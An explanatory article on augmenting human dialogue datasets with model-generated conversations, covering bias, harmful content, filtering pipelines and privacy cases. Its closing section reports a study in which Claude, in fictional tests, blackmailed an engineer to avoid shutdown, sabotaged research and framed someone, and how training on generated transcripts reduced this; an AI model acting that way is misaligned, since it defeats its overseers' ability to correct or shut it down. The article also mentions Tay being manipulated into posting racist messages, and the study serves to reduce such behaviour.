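# Adding model-generated conversations to human dialogue datasets: bias, harmful content and filtering

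## Conversation datasets, generated conversations and the two risks

In dialogue augmentation, a developer adds model-written conversations to human ones to get more text for training a chatbot. In a typical case, a team has about 10,000 human chats and wants a million. The team gives a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it receives) a handful of the chats as examples, perhaps with a topic or a short description of each speaker, and has it write the other 990,000. The model that writes the conversations is the generator, the material that starts off each conversation is the seed, and the model that the team then trains on the enlarged collection is the student.

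Generated conversations are appealing largely because they cost less. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one generated conversation at about a cent and the cost of one human-annotated example at $1.30, an estimate based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. At those rates, the missing 990,000 chats would cost about $1.3 million from people and about $10,000 from a model.

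But then 99 of every 100 chats in the collection come from the generator, along with their defects. The generated text may misrepresent groups of people, and it may contain hateful, sexually explicit or otherwise harmful passages, and the student model can learn both the bias and the harmful content.

### Where human conversations come from

Some developers scrape (copy) dialogue that people wrote for another purpose, which gives the largest collections. *Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2022) describes a set of one million emotional conversations from film subtitles. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), Rashkin, Smith and colleagues first trained their models on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. They worried that such models would pick up the "aggressive and callous" replies common online, and partly for that reason they collected gentler data of their own.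 Scraping a well-kept site can produce tidy text. For *DailyDialog* (2017), Li, Su and colleagues copied 13,118 dialogues from websites where learners of English practise conversation. These dialogues run to about eight turns each and mostly keep to one topic, such as a purchase in a shop or a summer trip.

Crowdsourced dialogue datasets are made by paying people to talk to each other. The Persona-Chat dataset, introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018), has 10,907 dialogues between randomly paired workers. Each worker received a persona, a character description of at least five short sentences, and played that character while getting to know the other. For EmpatheticDialogues, Rashkin and colleagues had 810 American workers describe situations in which they had felt a given emotion, then talk about them with a partner, which produced 24,850 conversations.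 Human data can be skewed too. The median EmpatheticDialogues worker took part in 8 conversations and the average worker in 61, so a minority supplied a large part of the data until the researchers capped further contributions.

The three datasets together hold fewer than 50,000 conversations. Logs of chatbot use are far bigger. WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, had a million conversations from 204,736 users in the version that *ReSURE* (2025) describes, and about 4.8 million conversations in the version that *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses. Researchers class these logs as real-world data, but ChatGPT wrote every reply, so the logs are already half model output before anyone adds generated conversations.

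### What the generator writes and what the team trains

A model may generate only one turn of a conversation. In *Weakly Supervised Data Augmentation Through Prompting for Dialogue Understanding*, Chen, Papangelis and colleagues (2022) removed the last turn from human dialogues in DailyDialog and had a language model write a new one in a specified mood.

A model can also paraphrase a user's question. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) took a single question that a user had asked a chatbot and had a model reword it several ways or write related questions. They used these as the earlier user turns, had a model answer them, and put the original question last. The result resembles a conversation with a user who keeps asking until satisfied.

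In other designs, the model writes one whole side of the conversation. In *Dialog Inpainting*, Dai, Chaganty and colleagues (2022) treated the sentences of an article as one speaker's turns and trained a model to guess what a curious reader might have asked before each one. They made more than 19 million dialogues this way from Wikipedia and web pages, when the largest human datasets for the same task held about 10,000 each. Every answer is a sentence from an existing document, so the generator could introduce bias only through the questions.

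Finally, the model can write everything in the conversation except the seed. In self-talk, one of the methods Graf and colleagues tried, a language model also plays the user, who may amend an instruction, ask for clarification or follow up on something the assistant has just said. Banerjee and colleagues gave their generator a random persona for the opening turn and built 105,005 conversations this way. UltraChat, an older set in which ChatGPT wrote both sides, has 1.5 million conversations. The published methods SODA, Synthetic-Persona-Chat and ConvoGen also belong in this group.

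The kind of model the team trains matters as much. A social chatbot learns to talk like one of the people in the data, so it may repeat either speaker's lines. An assistant learns mainly from the assistant's lines. In the fine-tuning that *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes, the student model learned to produce only those lines and read the user's turns as context. A conversation classifier, like the one Chen and colleagues trained, outputs only a label such as "angry" or "happy". It cannot repeat an insult from its training data to a user, though it can still learn to mislabel the way some group of people speaks.

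### How common generated conversations are now

Developers train a chatbot in stages. They first pretrain the model on general text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Often they add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. Developers use generated data mainly in these later stages. According to the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), it has gone from a niche technique to a core component of these stages.

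The clearest evidence comes from developers who publish their data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 2,268,468 fine-tuning examples for the smaller reasoning version. For ordinary chat, the developers took 83,054 prompts that people had written from WildChat and 6,800 from OpenAssistant, another open collection, and had the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 write the answers. Conversations in which a model plays both parts are much rarer in this family of datasets. The preference data for the non-reasoning version includes about 5,000 self-talk items and 5,000 with generated context, according to a table reprinted in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the two together make up 3.8% of the pairs.

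*Inoculation Midtraining* takes 100,000 of its 200,000 fine-tuning conversations from NVIDIA's open Nemotron chat set, which it describes as synthetic dialogues in several languages. NVIDIA states in the documentation for one of its models that it fine-tuned on synthetic data for coding, mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge, among other things, and that it has released major portions of the data. The description of its newer model, *nemotron 3.5 lightning*, is nearly the same.

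Generated replies are routine, but long generated conversations are still common in some datasets and rare in others. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares two popular open fine-tuning datasets and finds that 95.5% of the examples in Tulu are a single question and answer, while 70% of those in SmolTalk have more than one exchange. Long human conversations are scarce, which is one reason to generate them. Graf and colleagues compared a small Olmo model's replies late in a conversation with its replies to the same requests with no earlier conversation. After they added 10,000 generated conversations to the fine-tuning data, the late replies won 42.9% of the time, up from 30.1%, but the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 81.3 to 76.7.

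### Bias, inherited and amplified

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a dataset or model portrays, represents or serves groups of people. For example, a dataset may cast one group in servile roles or leave another out, and a chatbot may give some users worse answers because of the dialect they write in.

Take the gender of nurses. Suppose that 70% of the nurses in the human conversations are women, and 90% of those in the generated ones. If nurses are equally frequent in both, an equal mix has 80%. With a generated share *g* (generated conversations as a fraction of the whole training set), the mix has

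70 + 20*g* percent.

The team that stretched ten thousand chats to a million has *g* = 0.99, which gives 89.8%. Its human data hardly counts any more.

The team then trains a student on the equal mix and has it write many conversations that include a nurse. If 80% of those nurses are women, the student has inherited the generator's bias, which accounts for the ten points above the human figure. Passing a generator's bias to a student through generated data is called bias inheritance. If 95% are women, the student has amplified the bias, because it shows the pattern more strongly than its training data and, in this example, more strongly than the generator. Researchers also use the term "bias amplification" when a bias grows from round to round as each student writes the training data for the next.

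In a real system, the 80% could partly reflect the student's pretraining, since the student is usually a pretrained language model that may already have associated nurses with women. To find out, the team would have to train another student on the human data alone and compare the two. The 70% isn't a neutral standard either, because it depends on who wrote the human conversations and for what purpose.

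Van Duijn and colleagues explain that a bias can get stronger because generative models favour the most common patterns in what they have learned. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" seven times in ten, a model that always chose the most likely next word would write "she" every time. Generators normally choose with some randomness, which softens the effect. The same tendency contributes to model collapse, in which repeated training on model output leads to the loss of rare content and then of quality. This explanation comes from a textbook and doesn't establish how large the effect is in dialogue.

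### Harmful content

Harmful content covers hate, harassment, threats, sexually explicit material, encouragement of self-harm and similar text. Whoever filters the data defines the exact boundary in a written policy, and the makers of a romance chatbot will set it differently from the makers of a homework helper.

The subject of a conversation doesn't determine whether its text is harmful. When a user writes about wanting to die and the assistant answers with concern and the number of a crisis line, the conversation is a good one to learn from despite its grim subject. Another user might make a harmless request for a joke and get a racial slur. Developers deliberately include well-answered conversations on dangerous subjects. About 90,000 of the Olmo 3 examples, or 4%, start from prompts in three safety datasets, again with answers from DeepSeek R1. A filter that deleted every conversation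 containing an alarming word would remove much of this material, leaving the student with fewer examples of how to respond when a real user brings up such a subject.

Deleting bad conversations one at a time can remove much of the harmful content, since something like a slur is visible in the conversation where it occurs. But it can leave biases such as the skew toward female nurses in place, because each conversation with a female nurse is unobjectionable and the skew only shows up in a count over thousands of them. The two risks overlap, most clearly in hateful talk about a group.

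### The warnings of 2022

Chen and colleagues presented their work as a first step towards augmenting dialogue datasets by prompting a language model with a few examples, and they named harmful content and bias as risks. Their generator, GPT-J, was trained on a huge crawl of the web. They warned that "hurtful content" could leak into augmented datasets if nobody checked, and that the danger would be greater for chatbots, which might pass it on to users, than for their own classifiers. They also thought that a generator trained on such broad data might dilute the biases of a small human dataset, but might also reinforce them because it was continuing dialogues from that dataset.

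The researchers filtered the generated turns with a classifier that guessed each turn's mood, discarding those where it confidently disagreed with the mood they had asked for. They then retrained the classifier on what remained and repeated the process until the results stopped improving. Because the filter checked only mood, an insult could pass if its tone was cheerful, as requested. With a tenth of the human data plus generated turns, their mood classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels) of 0.686, against 0.641 for the best earlier system, which had used all of the human data. They reported no figure for bias or harmful content.

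Dai and colleagues collected 700 terms related to race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and other sensitive characteristics, and searched for dialogues that contained one of them together with an adjective that can have negative connotations. They focused on cases where the source passage had not mentioned the term, so the generator must have introduced it. Between 0.2% and 0.5% of the dialogues matched, which would come to about 23,000 to 57,000 dialogues across the 11.4 million Wikipedia passages. Without expert review, they could not establish whether these dialogues perpetuated unfair bias, since their human raters had judged whether the questions were relevant, specific and well answered. They advised users to take care. The search would also miss a skew like the one among nurses, which can occur without a negative adjective.

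Much of the later work measures usefulness in the same way. Banerjee and colleagues scored their student models by how often a judge model preferred the students' replies to a reference. Graf and colleagues used similar comparisons, plus tests of knowledge and instruction following. *Olmo 3* does report a safety score, which rose from 65.8 after fine-tuning to 70.7 in the finished 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. But the score reflects all of the model's training, from pretraining onwards, so a developer cannot use it to isolate the effect of the generated replies.

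## Three published methods for generating conversations

SODA (2022), Synthetic-Persona-Chat (2023) and ConvoGen (2025) all have a model write every line of a conversation. Each works in several steps that can add bias and harmful text or remove some of it. PersonaFactory (November 2026) rewrites existing chats instead.

### SODA: a conversation from a commonsense fact

In *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) wanted GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to generate a wide range of everyday conversations. Asking only for a long conversation between two people gave dull results, so they started each conversation from a different fact about social life.

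The facts came from Atomic10x, a database that West and colleagues had extracted from a language model. Each fact is a triple: an event, a relation, and a second event or state. One triple records that before a person moves a step closer to a goal, the person needs to take the first step. The researchers turned it into a conversation in four steps:

1. They put the triple into plain sentences with a template and gave the person a common American first name, Madeleine.
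2. They had GPT-3.5 expand the sentences into a story of two or three sentences. Madeleine acquired a coach, who encourages her.
3. When a triple mentioned only one person, they had GPT-3.5 name the other speaker by finishing a sentence about a conversation "between Madeleine and". Here it supplied "her coach".
4. They gave GPT-3.5 the story and the two speakers and had it write the whole conversation.

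Bias can enter at every step. The database may already be biased because a model wrote its facts. In the second step, GPT-3.5 fills in details the triple leaves open, such as who is the boss and who is the assistant. In the third, Kim and colleagues set GPT-3.5's randomness to zero, so it always gave its most likely answer. If "her mom" is even slightly more likely than "her dad" after a story about a sick child, GPT-3.5 will choose the mother for nearly every such story.

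The researchers sampled about 2.2 million conversations and kept 1,486,896. Most of the discarded ones had a defect of form.

| Filter | What it removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Repetition, missing speaker names | 6.3% |
| Length | Fewer than 4 or more than 20 turns | 5.7% |
| Number of speakers | More than two speakers | 11.3% |
| Non-human speakers | A dog, a broomstick, an imaginary friend | 5.6% |
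| Canary, a safety classifier for dialogue | Situations marked as needing intervention, such as crimes and emergencies | 4.3% |
| Rewire, a web service that detects toxic text | Scores above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexually explicit content | about 1% |
| GPT-3.5 as a checker | Conversations that had lost the event in the triple | about 5% |

If the two safety figures are shares of the original 2.2 million conversations, Canary removed about 95,000 and Rewire about 22,000. None of the seven filters screened for bias.

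Canary classifies the situation, so filtering with it can discard good responses to an emergency along with bad ones. Kim and colleagues added a second dataset, ProsocialDialog, when training their chatbot, COSMO, because chatbots often agree with toxic remarks. In ProsocialDialog's 58,000 conversations, one speaker steers the other away from harmful or unethical behaviour. The dataset also gave COSMO some training on difficult conversations.

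Kim and colleagues did take one step against bias. They replaced every name in the finished conversations with a random one from the 10,000 most common names among US Social Security applicants from 1990 to 2021, which cover 95% of the applicants. They did this because earlier work had found that chatbots talk differently to people whose names suggest a particular gender or ethnicity.

Swapping in random names removes any link between names and roles, such as if GPT-3.5 had called most bosses Michael and most cleaners Maria. The swap doesn't change pronouns or roles, so a skew towards female nurses would remain. In one published example, an overworked student called Yamir, usually a boy's name, is "she" throughout, presumably because GPT-3.5 had written about a girl. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of common names can misrepresent marginalised groups.

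Each dialogue cost about $0.02 to generate, or roughly $44,000 for all 2.2 million. Crowdworkers compared 300 SODA dialogues with 300 from DailyDialog and 300 from BlendedSkillTalk, a crowdsourced set of about 7,000 conversations that mix persona, empathy and knowledge. They preferred SODA for its natural flow, consistency, specificity and overall quality. Every difference was significant except the one with BlendedSkillTalk on how closely each turn depends on the ones before.

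These ratings call for some caution. The raters' agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. SODA won against two human datasets, but neither records spontaneous conversation, since one comes from language-learning websites and the other from paid workers. The raters also judged how well the dialogues read and did not assess how they portray people.

Kim and colleagues also did not measure whether COSMO had learned the biases of the model that generated its training data. On DailyDialog, judges preferred the replies of COSMO's 3-billion-parameter version to the original human replies in 55% of comparisons. On SODA's own conversations, they split 53 to 47 between the 11-billion-parameter version and GPT-3.5, a far larger model. COSMO had evidently learned a good deal from its generator.

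*Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual training collection, reran the recipe with a newer model to make 12,000 dialogues each in French, German, Italian and Spanish. It used another model to filter out profanity and replaced American names with ones that suit each language. A profanity filter is narrower than SODA's two safety filters, because it can miss threats and group insults that contain no swear words.

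### Synthetic-Persona-Chat: a generator and a critic

Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, started from Persona-Chat, a crowdsourced dataset of human conversations, and used a model with 24 billion parameters to generate 20,000 new conversations in the same style.

The researchers first expanded the set of persona sentences. They grouped the 4,723 sentences in Persona-Chat by subject and had the model generate the question that each group answers, such as "What is your job?". The model then added similar questions, bringing the total to 188. Next, the researchers repeatedly gave it five random persona sentences and told it to answer the questions as the person described. After removing near-duplicates, they had 10,371 sentences.

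To create a speaker, they drew sentences at random from a common pool until they had five that neither repeated nor contradicted one another. This can undo some stereotyping. When the model has to name a job for someone who bakes and has two children, it may well pick a stereotyped one, but the random draw will probably give that job to a speaker with quite different traits. The draw cannot correct for traits that are rare in the pool, though. If the model hardly ever generated a Muslim character or one who uses a wheelchair, there will be few of them among the new speakers.

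The researchers then paired speakers whose personas shared several subjects, expecting them to have more engaging conversations. For each pair, they gave the generator five sample conversations, and it wrote several candidates. A critic, which was the same model with different prompts, rejected candidates that contradicted the personas or were toxic. It chose the best of the rest by a vote across prompts about depth, coherence and similar qualities. The researchers added the chosen conversations to the pool of samples for the next iteration, and ran three iterations.

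According to Jandaghi and colleagues, the toxicity check detects harmful traits "including bias and hate". Its whole prompt is "Is this conversation toxic? Why?", followed by the conversation. The prompt doesn't define toxicity or mention bias. When the researchers tested the quality prompts on pairs of human-rated conversations, the prompts picked the better one 84% to 96% of the time, but the researchers reported no such test for the toxicity prompt. Using the same model to write and check conversations is also a weakness, because it may fail to flag the stereotypes it tends to write. Jandaghi and colleagues accept that sharing the model limits the quality of the data.

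They measured the toxicity of the results with Perspective, an online tool that scores text from 0 to 1. The table shows how many conversations fell in the middle and top bands.

| Dataset | Toxicity 0.2–0.8 | Toxicity above 0.8 | Profanity 0.2–0.8 | Profanity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat | 4,448 | 53 | 1,676 | 57 |
| Generated, iteration 1 | 1,192 | 3 | 340 | 3 |
| Generated, iteration 2 | 1,096 | 1 | 345 | 1 |
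| Generated, iteration 3 | 1,088 | 1 | 376 | 0 |

Another 10,875 Persona-Chat conversations appear in the lowest toxicity band. The three bands seem to overlap, since their counts add up to more conversations than the dataset contains. A conversation probably counts in every band that one of its turns reaches.

The generated conversations are clearly less rude than the human-written ones. Almost all of the drop came by the end of the first iteration, and Jandaghi and colleagues attribute it to a toxicity filter built into the model, so the counts are weak evidence that the critic works. Moderate profanity rose slightly, from 340 conversations to 376. Before release, the researchers removed every conversation that Perspective had marked as strongly toxic.

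Perspective can flag quite mild language. In one removed conversation, a restaurant worker calls the boss "a real jerk". A skew in who gets which job would not affect Perspective's scores.

The researchers also ran a Turing test. Annotators saw a human and a generated conversation between the same two personas and had to spot the generated one. They identified it 17.2% of the time after the first iteration, 18.5% after the second and 8.8% after the third. The last figure is less reliable because 56% of the comparisons in that iteration were ties, agreement between annotators had fallen from 0.41 to 0.22 (on a scale where 0 is chance), and only 11 people took part, against 50 in the first iteration. Crowdworkers reciting an assigned persona can also sound artificial, which makes generated conversations harder to spot.

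The generated conversations covered a slightly narrower range of topics than Persona-Chat, even though the researchers had more than doubled the number of persona sentences. Jandaghi and colleagues sorted the topics into a tree, from general to specific. Both datasets had 27 topics at the most general level, but at the third level the generated set had 403, 14% fewer than Persona-Chat's 470. The researchers also say their method cannot produce realistic low-quality conversations, in which someone interrupts, loses the connection or struggles with the language.

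### ConvoGen: a group chat of agents

*ConvoGen* (Gody, Goudy and Tawfik, 2025) splits the writing among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. This makes it easier to generate conversations among more than two speakers.

First, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes what the researchers call an experience. It consists of two to five people who know each other, a situation that brings them together, a topic and an opening line. Each person has a name, a job, hobbies, memories and a way of speaking. In some experiments, the researchers gave GPT-4o personas from Persona-Chat or a large public collection, and it wrote only the rest.

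Each person then becomes an agent in a group chat. A manager picks the next speaker based on the conversation so far and the agents' names and descriptions, and sends each message to all the agents. The agents' messages were too long at first, so the researchers limited each one to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The manager is a possible source of bias that the older methods lack. If it selected the software engineer to speak more often than the woman who stays at home, the conversation would be lopsided even if every line were harmless. Gody and colleagues did not report how many turns each speaker got.

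GPT-4o also needs an example of an experience to imitate. To save space, the researchers put only one example in each prompt, which produces eight new experiences. Reusing the same example makes the results very similar, so the researchers use iterative sampling, in which they store the new experiences and draw the next example from them.

This creates a small feedback loop, since the generator's output becomes part of its input. Suppose the store begins with one example and every example is equally likely to be selected. After one prompt it holds nine examples, eight of them new, so the second prompt has an eight-in-nine chance of imitating generated text. A dataset of 500 conversations takes about 63 prompts, and by the end most examples will have been modelled on other generated text. If the first batch pairs male engineers with wives at home, later batches may repeat the pattern.

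The published procedure has no step that removes such an experience from the store. Synthetic-Persona-Chat has a similar loop, but its critic selects what goes back in. Both loops are milder than training a model on its own output, because the model stays the same and the next dataset can start afresh.

The instructions to GPT-4o may push the output in the same direction. They tell it to choose a profession for each speaker and suggest "software engineer, baker, house wife". The third is the only one that specifies a gender, and it appears in every prompt that asks GPT-4o to invent the personas. Models tend to follow the examples in their instructions, so this line could well produce more housewives than a neutral one would. Counting the professions of the men and women in the output would be an easy way to check, but Gody and colleagues gave no such count.

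In their conclusion, they warn that generated content can amplify harmful or explicit material and carry biases, and they call for safety filters. They describe no such filter in their own pipeline and don't report measuring either problem. They measured how varied the vocabulary is and how well each conversation fits its experience. Another model scored the fit, with averages between 4.75 and 4.90 out of 5. A stereotyped character who behaves exactly as described would score well on fit.

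### Why a varied vocabulary does not mean varied people

Gody and colleagues measured vocabulary diversity with MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity. A program reads a text word by word and tracks the number of different words as a share of all words in the current stretch. When the share drops below 72%, the program starts a new stretch. The score is the average length of a stretch, in words.

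In a text that begins "The nurse said the doctor said", the first five words include four different words, or 80%. The sixth word repeats "said", so the share drops to four in six, or 67%, and the stretch ends at six words. A text that keeps introducing new words has longer stretches and a higher score.

The human datasets scored 49.6 (Persona-Chat), 53.4 (DailyDialog) and 63.5 (EmpatheticDialogues). ConvoGen's ten datasets scored between 80.1 and 129.1. Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues reported 68.0 for SODA, but they also reported 63.0 for DailyDialog, nearly ten points more than Gody and colleagues did.

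Part of ConvoGen's lead comes from a wordier style. The highest scores came from datasets generated before the 30-token limit, whose messages averaged between 54 and 96 words, compared with 12 to 14 in the human data. Gody and colleagues compare those scores to those of academic writing and say that so much diversity is unusual for casual conversation. With the limit, the scores fell to between 80 and 102.

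Iterative sampling made little difference to MTLD. It raised the score by three or four points in four of five comparisons and lowered it by one point in the fifth. But MTLD is a poor test of iterative sampling, which was meant to make the conversations less alike, because the researchers calculated the score for each conversation separately and then took the average. If one conversation between an engineer and a housewife had an MTLD of 129, a dataset of 500 copies of it would also average 129, despite containing only two people.

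A model can also score high on diversity without a persona. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, gave 100 creative-writing tasks to DeepSeek-V3. When the model had no persona and its answers were kept to about the length of the human ones, it repeated its wording less than the human writers did on three measures.

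The researchers then had it answer as each of 100 personas. Some descriptions were detailed, such as a PR manager with experience of press releases for influencers, and others gave only the job. The detailed descriptions did not make the wording noticeably more varied. These were single answers rather than dialogues, but they show that neither a rich vocabulary nor a detailed persona guarantees a variety of people. To check for that variety, a developer has to count who appears in the data and in what roles.

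### PersonaFactory: rewriting existing chats

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) keeps what a user asked for and changes how the user phrases it. The dataset has 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. Of these, 58% start from real user logs in WildChat, and the rest start from two synthetic datasets.

The researchers built a bank of 743,010 personas that describe who each person is and how they type. They then matched personas to chats and had a model rewrite each user message in the persona's style without changing the request. They used another prompt to generate new assistant replies to the rewritten messages.

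The biggest change from the older methods is how the personas get their traits. In early trials, the most common occupations for Swiss personas were watchmaker and software engineer, while personas from Eastern Europe and Asia tended to work in farming. So instead of letting the model choose, the researchers drew each occupation from a list of 575 without regard to the country, and told the model not to replace it with one the country is famous for. They also told the model that a habit that would fit most people of a region, gender or level of education is a stereotype.

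A model that had written none of the personas then scored each one for stereotyping and other criteria, and flagged 0.2% of them. Using a separate judge avoids the weakness of Synthetic-Persona-Chat's critic. But the judge scored one persona at a time, so it could not have detected that the set contained too many Swiss watchmakers.

Doan and colleagues published counts for their whole persona bank, whereas SODA and ConvoGen were released without them. The personas are 48.9% female, 49.1% male and 2.0% non-binary. They are younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than real populations, and students and technology workers are overrepresented. Drawing country and job independently removed the link between them but did not make the bank representative.

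*Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that directly controls the mix of user behaviour across the dataset. Even when every dialogue fits its persona, the collection as a whole can have the wrong mix, with too few brief users, for example. Liu and colleagues sorted reference conversations into groups by the user's behaviour and generated from each group in proportion to its size. The average distance between the generated and reference mixes was 0.177, where 0 means identical. Seven earlier methods, including the one behind Synthetic-Persona-Chat, scored 0.234 at best. Liu and colleagues matched behaviour such as politeness and persistence, but did not look at how groups of people are portrayed.

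*SDialog* (2025), a Python toolkit for generating dialogues, also improves record-keeping by tracking where each one came from. A developer who finds a bad conversation can then trace it to its source and look for others like it.

PersonaFactory also adds a new risk on the assistant's side, because the model that writes the replies sees the user's persona and is told to avoid heavy jargon if the person's education suggests it would be unfamiliar. In a trial with 1,000 conversations, showing the model the persona cut the median reply from 521 words to 266. Doan and colleagues then leave the persona out of the training data, so that the student model learns to adapt to the way people type.

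This is meant to make the replies suit the user. But the student could learn to give less complete answers to people who write in dialect or make spelling mistakes. The instructions reduce this risk by requiring fully correct answers whoever is asking. A developer could test for the problem by sending the student the same question in several styles and comparing how complete the answers are.

Harmful content gets less attention than stereotypes. The final check covers six kinds of failure: the wrong language, broken instructions, cut-off text, invented personal experiences, incoherence and not answering the request. It passed 78.9% of 1.6 million conversations. The check does not cover hateful or sexually explicit text, and since the rewriting preserves the request, an abusive request in a WildChat log can remain in the rewritten conversation. Doan and colleagues acknowledge a similar privacy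 problem, because personal details that remain in the logs can also carry over.

Rewriting synthetic chats made the users' typing more varied and more like that of real people, but rewriting real WildChat logs somewhat narrowed the range of styles. The researchers think rewriting real logs is useful mainly for adding languages.

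## Deciding whether to add generated conversations

A low price alone is not enough reason for a developer to use generated conversations. A better reason is that a model can produce conversations that people cannot supply or should not have to. The main objections are about what a dataset loses when a model writes every speaker's lines.

### Private conversations

Some of the conversations that would be most useful for training a chatbot are too private to share. In *Does Collaborative Human-LM Dialogue Generation Help Information Extraction from Human Dialogues?*, Lu, Haduong and colleagues (2023) trained a model to extract the details of car accidents from calls to an insurer. They had 34 transcribed calls, which they could not publish, and only 7 were left for training after they set some aside for tuning and testing. They produced 235 more calls by having people edit ChatGPT's drafts.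 Adding these raised the model's F1 score on real calls by 25% in relative terms, and the researchers could release the generated calls publicly. Their model only extracts information, so the gain may not carry over to a chatbot.

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda shows what can go wrong when a company uses private conversations anyway. ScatterLab, a startup in Seoul, launched Luda in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company had trained it on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. About 600,000 people had submitted these messages to other ScatterLab apps, one of which analysed couples' chats for signs of affection. Luda chose its replies from a bank of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties.

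Users soon found personal details in the replies, and Luda told some of them that it hated lesbians. ScatterLab withdrew the chatbot after about three weeks. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000). The apps' privacy policies had mentioned developing new services, but the commission ruled that this did not mean users had agreed to have their messages used for Luda.

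ScatterLab relaunched Luda in October 2022. According to the company, it had pseudonymised its training messages, and Luda now answered with model-generated sentences instead of sentences users had written. This change removed the most direct route for a leak, but the model had still learned from private messages. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a generative model can reproduce exact snippets of its training data. Developers can limit this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the model's output only slightly, but a stronger guarantee tends to make the generated text less useful.

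The privacy argument for generated conversations is strongest when the generator has never seen the private ones. Lu and colleagues came close to this by starting each generated call from an expert-written list of accident details.

### Abuse in human chats

Human chats contain a lot of harmful material. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations between visitors to their free website and 25 models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of them, including 33,968 for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment and 3,591 for hate. The researchers also found many harmful conversations the tool missed.

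In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) re-examined the 777,453 English conversations in that set, combining the moderation results with a search for insults, threats and attempts to override a model's rules. Zhao, Ren and colleagues, who released WildChat in 2024, also used two detectors.

| Log | What the researchers counted | Share flagged |
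|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, all languages | Conversations | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | Conversations | 6.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | User turns | 5.0% |
| WildChat | User turns | 10.5% |
| WildChat | Chatbot replies | 6.6% |

These figures overstate how often users insult the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues examined 223 turns that only the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate, and found that 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked it to write something toxic, such as a racist joke. After correcting for false alarms, the researchers estimated that 0.9% of user turns mistreat the assistant.

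The figures also don't apply to every chatbot. Many visitors to the LMSYS site came to test the models, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their results as rates for ordinary use. The share of conversations with harassment from users ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of that difference was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it probably reflects who chose each model more than how the model behaved. A developer of a homework helper, for example, should measure the rates in its own logs.

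Some of the harmful text came from the models. Zheng and colleagues found flagged replies in 2.7% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, an open model (13,463 of 490,712), and in 0.2% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat, which had more safety training (53 of 29,971). Part of the gap is due to the two models having different users. Still, a developer can often keep the human messages and have a safer model rewrite the replies, as the developers of Olmo 3 did with WildChat.

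Abuse in human logs is a weak reason to replace them entirely. Deleting every flagged conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M would leave 945,573 conversations. Abuse that the moderation tool missed would remain, and so would subtler biases, such as the skew in who is described as a nurse. A generator may reproduce those biases too. Generated text tends to be less toxic, as the toxicity scores for Synthetic-Persona-Chat suggest, but a student model trained on no conversations with rude users has no examples of how to answer them.

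Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed because it accepted live input from strangers without adequate checks, although people often cite it as a warning about human data. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. Some of the worst posts came from a command that made Tay repeat what a user had typed, and a cleaner training set would not have prevented those.

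### Conversations written to order

Some kinds of conversation are too rare in logs for a student model to learn much from them. The moderation tool flagged only 863 of the million LMSYS conversations for self-harm, and nobody had ensured that the replies were good. A developer can use a generator to produce hundreds of such conversations, each with a careful answer.

The best evidence that this can work is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers tried to train these behaviours away with generated text.

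The researchers first had Claude generate about 10,000 transcripts of situations much like the tests and kept only those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then told Claude to think carefully about ethics when generating transcripts, and deleted that instruction before training. The resulting transcripts explained more of why the assistant acted as it did, and the rate fell to about 3%. With a larger set of 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

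A different kind of dataset, with only three million tokens, matched the result of the 85 million. In its conversations, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The researchers had Claude draft each answer, then gave it a relevant passage of Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, and had it rewrite the draft. When they trained a model on the unrevised drafts, it misbehaved 19% of the time. Claude could evidently improve its own drafts when it had a detailed standard to follow, which the critic behind Synthetic-Persona-Chat lacked.

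In a separate experiment, generated documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, but this material was not dialogue. When the researchers turned documents about the constitution into chats, the model learned the constitution's contents less well.

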